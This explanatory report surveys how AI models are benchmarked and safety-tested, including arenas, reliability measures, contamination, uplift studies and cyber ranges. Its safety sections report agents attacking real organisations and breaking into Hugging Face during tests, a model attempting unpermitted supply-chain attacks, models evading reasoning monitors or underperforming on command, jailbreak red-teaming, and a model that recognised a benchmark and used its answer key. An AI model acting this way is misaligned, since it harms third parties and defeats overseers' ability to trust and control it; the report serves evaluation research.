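| AA-Briefcase | Project work that graders prefer to other models' work | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic), rating of 1812 |

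Six models each lead at least one test, so the best model for a buyer depends on the job. The percentages aren't comparable across tests. For example, GDP.pdf has the lowest percentage, but it gives no credit for an answer that misses even one point.

In preference arenas, people choose which of two answers they like better. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points.

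Artificial Analysis uses human graders for AA-3D, a test of building interactive 3D scenes. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on this test with a rating of 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 1271. If the ratings follow the Elo scale used in chess, graders would prefer Claude Fable 5.2's work to GPT-6.2 Astra's about 43% of the time.

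A preference rating has no pass mark, because it only compares models with one another. It also depends on what voters can see in a minute or so. They can tell whether a 3D scene looks good, but they may not notice that a well-written answer about tax is wrong. A longer or better-formatted answer can also win votes without being more useful. If the bank ran an arena with its own customers, the agent that tells a fraud victim "your money is on its way" might well get more votes than the one that asks her to wait.

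METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures performance by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's chance of success usually falls as the human time rises, so METR fits a curve to the results and reports the model's time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply it falls. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task, an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 90% chance on a task of about 53 minutes.

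So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can expect the model to complete a day's work. The eight hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs. In METR's first results, from March 2025, a leading model had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Leading models now have far longer horizons, which are harder to measure because METR needs tasks well above a model's horizon to see where it starts to fail, and somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days on those tasks.

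### Combined indices

An index combines several tests into one number. Knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 5.5 led with 58 when version 5 of the index came out on 27 October. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

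Scores from different versions of an index aren't comparable. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 3 September, the model scored 61. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and four weeks later it scored 57. A reader who didn't know that Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between might think that OpenAI had made the model worse and then partly fixed it.

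An average can also hide a loss. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the index but three points lower on the firm's separate index of coding agents. Most of that loss came from one test, in which the new model more often left out key facts. A company that chose a coding assistant using only the main index could have switched to a worse one.

### Speed and cost

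Engineers had standard speed tests for computers long before they had them for language models. According to *Benchmarking AI*, Dhrystone appeared in 1984, and the SPEC tests moved from artificial exercises to practical workloads in 1989. MLPerf, an industry set of tests, measures how fast different combinations of chips and software run the same AI models. MLPerf scores therefore don't measure whether one model gives better answers than another.

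A test result also goes out of date quickly. Nutanix, a software company, reports in its magazine that MLPerf is moving from two rounds of results a year to rolling submissions because software now improves faster than hardware. In the last twice-yearly round, six-month-old Nvidia systems ran one reasoning test 2.77 times as fast per chip as when they first appeared, almost entirely because of better software.

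Users care more about how fast a particular service feels. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest at generating text, at 939 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the quickest to respond, with a delay of 0.35 seconds. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for intelligence, so "best performance" could have meant any of the three models.

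The price per token doesn't show what a job costs, because some models use far more tokens than others. Gemini 4 Argon wrote 62,000 tokens for the average index task in September, while GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000. Cost per task accounts for the difference in token use. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task.

Whether a higher success rate is worth a higher price depends on how much each failure costs. Suppose one model costs a bank 10p per request and settles 93% of requests, while another costs 80p and settles 95%. If each unsettled request takes £6 of staff time, the first model costs 52p per request in total and the second £1.10. If each unsettled request costs £60 instead, the second model is cheaper, at £3.80 per request against £4.30.

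### Guessing

A model that doesn't know the answer can say so or guess. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, so guessing never hurts the score and sometimes helps. The AA-Omniscience test measures guessing separately, using what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of questions on which the model guesses, out of those it doesn't answer correctly.

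In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The October figures from Artificial Analysis were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. If two models each lacked the answers to 400 questions out of 1,000, their accuracy would be the same, but the one with a rate of 59% would give 236 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% would give 16.

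A low guessing rate isn't enough by itself either, because a model could get one by declining questions it could have answered. Buyers need both numbers. The guessing rate counts for 5% of the index, so cutting it from 59% to 4% would add only 2.75 points. It might matter more than that to the bank, because a customer who asks whether a payment will arrive before her rent is due would be better off being passed to a colleague than being given a confident wrong date.

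The firm's separate Decision Index scores confidence directly. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 100, with right answers above 50 and wrong ones below. Greater confidence raises the score of a right answer and lowers that of a wrong one.

### Reliability

Suppose an agent settles any request 90% of the time, and each run is independent. The chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%. A second agent always settles nine of ten equally common kinds of request and always fails on the tenth, so it also averages 90%. A bank using the second agent can send the tenth kind to its staff and let the agent handle everything else, but with the first agent it never knows which requests to check.

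Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures to capture differences like this. They cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles small changes, predicts when it is likely to fail, and has only minor failures. One measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. With enough runs, the first of the two agents would score 0.64 and the second would score 1. An agent that failed every run of every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

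The researchers used two benchmarks: GAIA, which sets research tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that sometimes failed, and with data in different formats. They also asked the agents how confident they were and used an AI judge to check for broken rules. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports results for 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

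Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled a broken tool well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. The bank would need that ability if it wanted the agent to pass difficult cases to staff.

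Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean how little damage an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task and nobody is attacking it. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtract the result from 1. A minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1, so an agent that commits a minor breach on 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a serious breach on 1%. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging could hide a rare disaster. The most common breach on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

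The evidence is fairly narrow because it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and only 26 of the 50 airline tasks were usable, as the other 24 had errors. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 are more reliable. But it supports the team's request that NIST treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, which the draft mostly treats as a trade-off between cost and precision. An agent that is right 90% of the time could be useful to a staff member who checks its work but still be a bad choice to run the line alone.

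### Contamination, saturation and selective submission

Public benchmarks tend to become less useful with age because people discuss the questions online and those discussions end up in training data. Newer models may then reproduce memorized answers to questions that older models had to solve.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for signs of contamination while building a price index for AI services. Zhu combined 4,605 published scores into a single capability scale, using ten long-running benchmarks to link older models with newer ones. Nine of these could be tested for contamination, and six of the nine behaved differently for newer models than for older ones in a way that contamination could explain. Dropping the six barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998). But under two of three statistical methods, it roughly halved the part of the price fall that Zhu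 had attributed to rising capability. Old benchmarks may therefore still rank models correctly after they stop measuring the size of the differences accurately.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that all the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can't separate them, even if none of them has seen the questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from its index for this reason. The usual remedy is harder questions. For CritPt v2, the firm started with 70 physics problems and removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and would score 84% on the full set if it can still solve the other 30. A low score on a new test may therefore only mean that the testers removed the easy questions.

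Developers can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants of its models on LMArena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct this error, but the developer would still have learned what voters like from testing the variants. An arena could limit these advantages by capping private entries and publishing all their scores.

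### Private test data

Keeping the questions secret is the main defence against contamination. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight. NIST (2026) went further in July with its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models in a closed environment on data that their developers can't see. Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests.

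Secrecy makes some problems harder to find. Outside researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because they could read the tasks. With a private test, everyone else has to trust whoever holds the questions to check the answer key. Secrecy also does not prevent questions from becoming too easy, or stop a developer from training a model on similar tasks until it is good at that type of test and little else. NIST's programme is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can decline to take part.

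Private data also doesn't make a test relevant to a particular job. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the current tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may be possible once there are many more tasks. In the first three tests, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The bank would learn very little from them about lost cards. It would learn even less about fraud, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as focused on "AI model safety analysis". NIST describes it as an evaluation of performance.

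## Controlled tests of safety

Safety evaluators can use most of the methods of performance testing, including set tasks, repeated runs and scoring rules. But harm can come from the model acting alone, from a person it helps, or from a person who gets past its safeguards, and each needs a different kind of test. Evaluators mostly use four test designs.

| Design | Question | What testers do | What they count |
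|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Can the model do something harmful? | Set it a harmful task in a contained environment, usually with safeguards off | Tasks or steps completed |
| Uplift study | Does the model help people do it? | Give the same task to people with the model and people without it | The difference in success between the groups |
| Safeguard test | Will the model help anyone who asks? | Send it harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and have skilled people try to get round its refusals | Refusals, wrongful refusals, and the effort needed to break through |
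| Propensity test | Will the model do it when nobody asks? | Give it ordinary work and an opportunity to deceive, disobey or do damage | How often it takes the opportunity |

### Dangerous capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike some earlier ranges, it has no weak route that AISI planted for models to find.

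AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its fastest run took five hours. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

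A fall in cost from $429 to $168 would count as an improvement in a performance test, but here it means that a criminal would need less money.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other test conditions. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login details, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was also smaller than most companies', and the models had no internet access.

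AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' abilities, but not for their success in attacking real companies, where staff might notice the intrusion and stop it.

Test results also depend on the choice of target. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any at the top level, "elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty don't reliably predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

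A low score may reflect only weak elicitation. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes how staff spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%.

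To show that a low score reflects a model's ability, testers can report how much effort they made and check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. They can also give credit for partial progress. In April 2026, AISI tested models on a smaller, weakly defended network that took 32 steps to compromise. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, so its pass-or-fail score would have been zero, even though it completed 16 steps on average.

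These tests can themselves be dangerous. Testers need to remove safeguards to see a system's full capability, and a realistic test may need internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation, with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI had a similar failure in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Cutting off internet access reduces this risk but makes the test less like a real attack.

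### Uplift studies

A model can attack a computer network by itself, but a person has to do the laboratory work to make a biological weapon. Uplift studies therefore measure how much a model helps people. Two of the best-known results seem to conflict.

AISI asked people without scientific training to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.

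AISI scores AI-written protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scale was sound.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks and up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked in a laboratory without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

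The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

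Low numbers can't explain the whole gap between the studies, though. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group, or 19 people, would have finished, but only four did. The data are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as AISI found for writing protocols.

The results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different things. A protocol is text, and these models write text. The laboratory tasks also required people to keep cells alive, handle equipment and notice when something looked wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

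Bad advice also played a part. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Novices often couldn't catch these mistakes, though an expert might have. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models, also finds frequent errors, and concludes that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. In the paper's comparison, a 2026 model chose the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model chose the wrong ones. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with current models could have a different result.

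The two organisations also disagree about whether heavier use helps. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in growing cells, the only task where they could test for it. Neither finding is strong evidence about cause, because people who use a model more may differ in other ways, such as motivation.

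In another study, novices did biology tasks entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. That figure is also a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the AI group gave about three and a half times as many right answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical laboratory work. The studies fit that pattern, but they also differed in their participants, models and scoring rules.

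### Safeguards

In the simplest safeguard test, evaluators send a model a list of harmful requests and count the refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 83%.

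Red-teaming is a better test of how a system holds up against determined users, because testers can change their approach after each refusal. AISI has experts look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and records how long they take. In two biological misuse tests six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and over seven hours to break another. They eventually succeeded against every system AISI had tested by the time of its trends report.

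The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard shows how much protection it adds. A defence that takes a specialist seven hours to get past will probably stop most amateurs. But the figure depends on who the experts are and what they already know, and it applies only to the kind of misuse they tried. AISI found that companies often defended against biological misuse much more strongly than against other harmful requests. Models with published weights were especially hard to protect, because users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate filters.

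A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of a model's safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

A model that refuses everything scores 100% on refusing harmful requests, so a refusal rate means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless ones. Testers can measure both by pairing each harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one. For example, if a bank's AI agent refused every message containing the word "police", it would stop a woman from sending her savings to a scammer posing as a police officer, but it would also turn away a customer who wanted to attach a police report to a claim.

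Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Loosening the filter could reduce wrongful refusals, but it would let more harmful requests through.

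This trade-off is difficult in cybersecurity because a defender looking for a flaw may ask the same question as an attacker. OpenAI's models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, while approved security professionals can use a more permissive version of GPT-6.2. A single refusal rate for the model would therefore be wrong for some users.

A harmful answer also does not always lead to a harmful outcome. AISI warns that its red-teaming measures whether the model complies, not whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial gave many wrong answers even though they had no safety classifiers.

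### Propensities

In a propensity test, testers give the model an ordinary task and a chance to misbehave. For example, they might ask an agent to fix a program by a deadline and leave it a password it has no permission to use. They run many such scenarios, read the transcripts and count how often the model misbehaves, using a definition they set in advance.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. OpenAI, however, found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

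Both findings could be true, because a model can break fewer rules on average across many scenarios and still break more of them in one kind of scenario. AISI's result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let the model work on widely used software, while the bank might learn more from an average over office tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding contrasts the outside tests with OpenAI's description of a model that is good at "respecting task boundaries". Both the praise and the criticism are of little use to readers who don't know which scenarios were tested.

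Capability may also explain part of AISI's result. An older model may have attempted fewer supply-chain attacks because it lacked the skill to carry them out, even if it had the same propensity to attack. To separate skill from propensity, testers could instruct both models to carry out the attack in a sealed environment to see whether they can, then compare how often each does so without instructions.

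OpenAI's tests of monitoring show why the instructions given to a model matter. Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found that models in the Astra class could evade this monitoring, mostly in tests that told them to try. This is evidence of a capability, whereas propensity is how often the models hide their reasoning without being told to.

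The amount of pressure in a scenario also affects the rate of violations. A test will probably find many if breaking a rule is the only way to finish the task, but such a scenario may not resemble a normal working day. Even a badly behaved model will do well if the scenario gives it no reason to break a rule.

### Models that notice the test

A propensity test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. People often behave better when they know someone is watching, and a model may do the same if it can recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", a term that doesn't imply the model is conscious.

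*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the oddly specific questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, that it was taking a benchmark. It then worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

Anthropic also examined its models' internal activity and found signs that they had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned in about 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that reading only what a model writes could miss many of the cases in which it recognises a test.

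Recognising a test matters most if it changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, have the most direct evidence that it does. The model they studied took more covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus the rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes against its developer in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. If being in a test reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, which exceeds the limit the model seemed to meet. The 20 points are hypothetical, and nobody has measured a gap of that size for scheming in real use.

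Testers have to compare the settings directly, because averaging over more runs wouldn't reveal a difference between them. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

By the time of its trends report, however, AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems and had not detected any that deliberately underperformed in a test without being told to. A model can also recognise a coding problem as a benchmark question and still solve it in the usual way. In the BrowseComp case, recognising the test raised the model's score, which made the score a less reliable measure of research skill but did not indicate that the model was hiding a dangerous ability.

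AISI's finding also has limits. AISI showed that models can underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor, and its detection methods became less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. Its report doesn't cover the models of 2026. Given the evidence, developers shouldn't assume that a low rate of deception in tests will hold in use, but the evidence doesn't show that models usually behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

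Whether a model recognised a test matters more for some safety claims than for others. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, so the claim that it can do so holds whether or not it recognised a test. A low rate of deception is much less reliable evidence, because a model might suppress deception if it thought someone was watching.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving a model the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. The bank could do this by rewriting its invented fraud cases in the style of real customer messages, including spelling mistakes. However, some scenarios have no everyday version to compare with, such as a model finding an unguarded copy of its own weights.

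### From a result to a decision

A developer needs a threat scenario before it can act on a test result. The scenario describes who would cause the harm, how, and what currently stops them. For Zero Energy, it might involve a criminal with a few hundred dollars and no hacking skill who wants to steal a company's research. The test shows that the cost of running the model wouldn't stop this person. The public version's safeguards or the company's security staff might, but AISI tested neither.

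The developer also needs a threshold, the level of capability at which it has promised to act. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general instruction. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level, because the models met the second criterion on Zero Energy. The failures on Irregular's elite challenges don't change that, since meeting either criterion is enough.

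Thresholds still leave room for judgement. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices but had no security team, so a sceptic could say that its network wasn't well defended.

Tests are imprecise and can miss abilities, so a cautious developer leaves a margin below the threshold. One way to do this is to take precautions unless the tests can rule out the dangerous level. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its early tests didn't prove that the model was at the Critical level, but OpenAI couldn't rule it out, so it strengthened its testing of safeguards and security. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed in the system card that the model had reached that level.

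Uplift studies need a margin too. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if its model doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The best estimate from Hong and colleagues is a 1.4-fold increase, but their range extends to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out a doubling. If the threshold were a tripling, the trial would support a claim that mid-2025 models were below it for novices like those in the trial. A developer that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would have an incentive to run small trials, since they rarely find significant differences.

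A precise answer can require many participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable red teams, divided among the four kinds of risk and three experimental groups.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as its size. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report states that the study was not statistically significant and included no laboratory work, and Reflection used it as only one input to its assessment.

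Comparing a new model with an existing one measures marginal risk, the extra danger from one more release. This makes sense for a single decision, because people would still have Kimi K3 if Beam were withheld. But if five developers in turn each release a model that gives 1.2 times as much help as the last, the fifth model gives about 2.5 times as much help as the starting level, even though no single release looks like a large step.

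A safety test can inform the decision about what to do with a model but can't settle it, because the decision also depends on how much good the model would do and how much risk is acceptable to impose on other people. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its Critical rating, with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who wanted broader access.

### Proofs and safety cases

None of these tests justifies calling a model "verified safe". Each covers certain harms, under certain conditions, for one version of a system, which the developer may change the following week. Formal verification can support a stronger claim, because a mathematical proof covers every permitted input, including ones no tester thought of.

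Proving that a program meets its specification works best for small pieces of ordinary software. In 2009, a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The core has about 8,700 lines of code, and proving it took years. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

Researchers can also verify some small neural networks. In 2017, a Stanford team proved several properties of the networks in an experimental system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. For most of the networks, the team proved that the system would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft within a certain range was straight ahead and approaching.

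A large language model has billions of weights, which makes a similar proof far harder. Engineers could also write the rule about aircraft as a formula, but nobody has a formula for whether a response helps a fraudster.

Even a proof about the ordinary code around the model shows only that the code meets the stated requirement. If the bank proved that no transfer above £5,000 can leave an account without staff approval, a fraudster could still persuade a customer to make 20 transfers of £4,900 and take £98,000.

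When developers can't prove that a system is safe, they can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for cyber risk. The sketch relies on inability, the claim that a system can't do something dangerous even without safeguards. To support this claim, a developer would have to list the ways an attacker could use the model, show that the tests cover the skills needed for each of these attacks, and show that the model failed the tests despite serious efforts to make it succeed.

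A safety case adds the reasoning that connects a test result to a conclusion, which lets a critic look for the weakest step. It can also show how doubts add up. If the argument depends on four independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only about 81% sure of the conclusion.

The template makes the simplest argument, which is that the model is unable to cause harm. A developer whose model can break into Zero Energy can no longer make this argument for cyber risk. OpenAI would instead have to argue that its safeguards will stop most attackers, that it will detect the others quickly, and that nobody will steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards. AISI's red-teaming experts broke the safeguards of every system they tried, so the argument would have to depend on how long an attack takes and how fast the developer can respond.

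## Tests of data security

Data security testers try to steal the data a model learned from and the data it handles in use, or at least check every way a thief could reach it. A model's weights need the same kind of test. A developer whose model can break into company networks has to argue, among other things, that nobody will steal the weights, and tests of the model's behaviour can't support that claim.

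NIST classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to stop the system from working, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. If the system generates text or images, an attacker may also want to use it for something its operator forbids.

A score on such attacks means something different from a performance score. The bank chose its 400 requests because they were typical, so the share that its agent settles roughly predicts the share it will settle in an ordinary month. A security tester chooses inputs because they might do damage, so a 3% success rate for those inputs doesn't mean that 3% of customers will lose their data.

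### Training data

Suppose the bank trains its model further on 50,000 old customer chats to give it the right tone. Some of the chats contain addresses and account details. Those details may now be in the model's weights, so a lookup tool that opens only the logged-in customer's account can't protect them.

Memorization means that particular training data is encoded in the weights strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output that data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, treat memorization as a property of the model and extraction as an observable consequence of it. Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker learns that a certain record was in the training data but doesn't necessarily recover its contents.

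In the usual extraction test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match doesn't prove memorization, because some text is easy to predict. For example, any decent model could finish "Is there anything else I can help you" without having been trained on the customer service chat it came from.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that testing for memorization requires matched text, meaning passages of the same kind, length and source that the model never saw in training. The model can't have memorized those passages, so if it reproduces any, they must have been predictable. The need for this comparison is clearest when a prompt includes a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Capable models do this almost equally well with training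 text and new text, so a high success rate isn't evidence of memorization. The need is less obvious with a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method worked on a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

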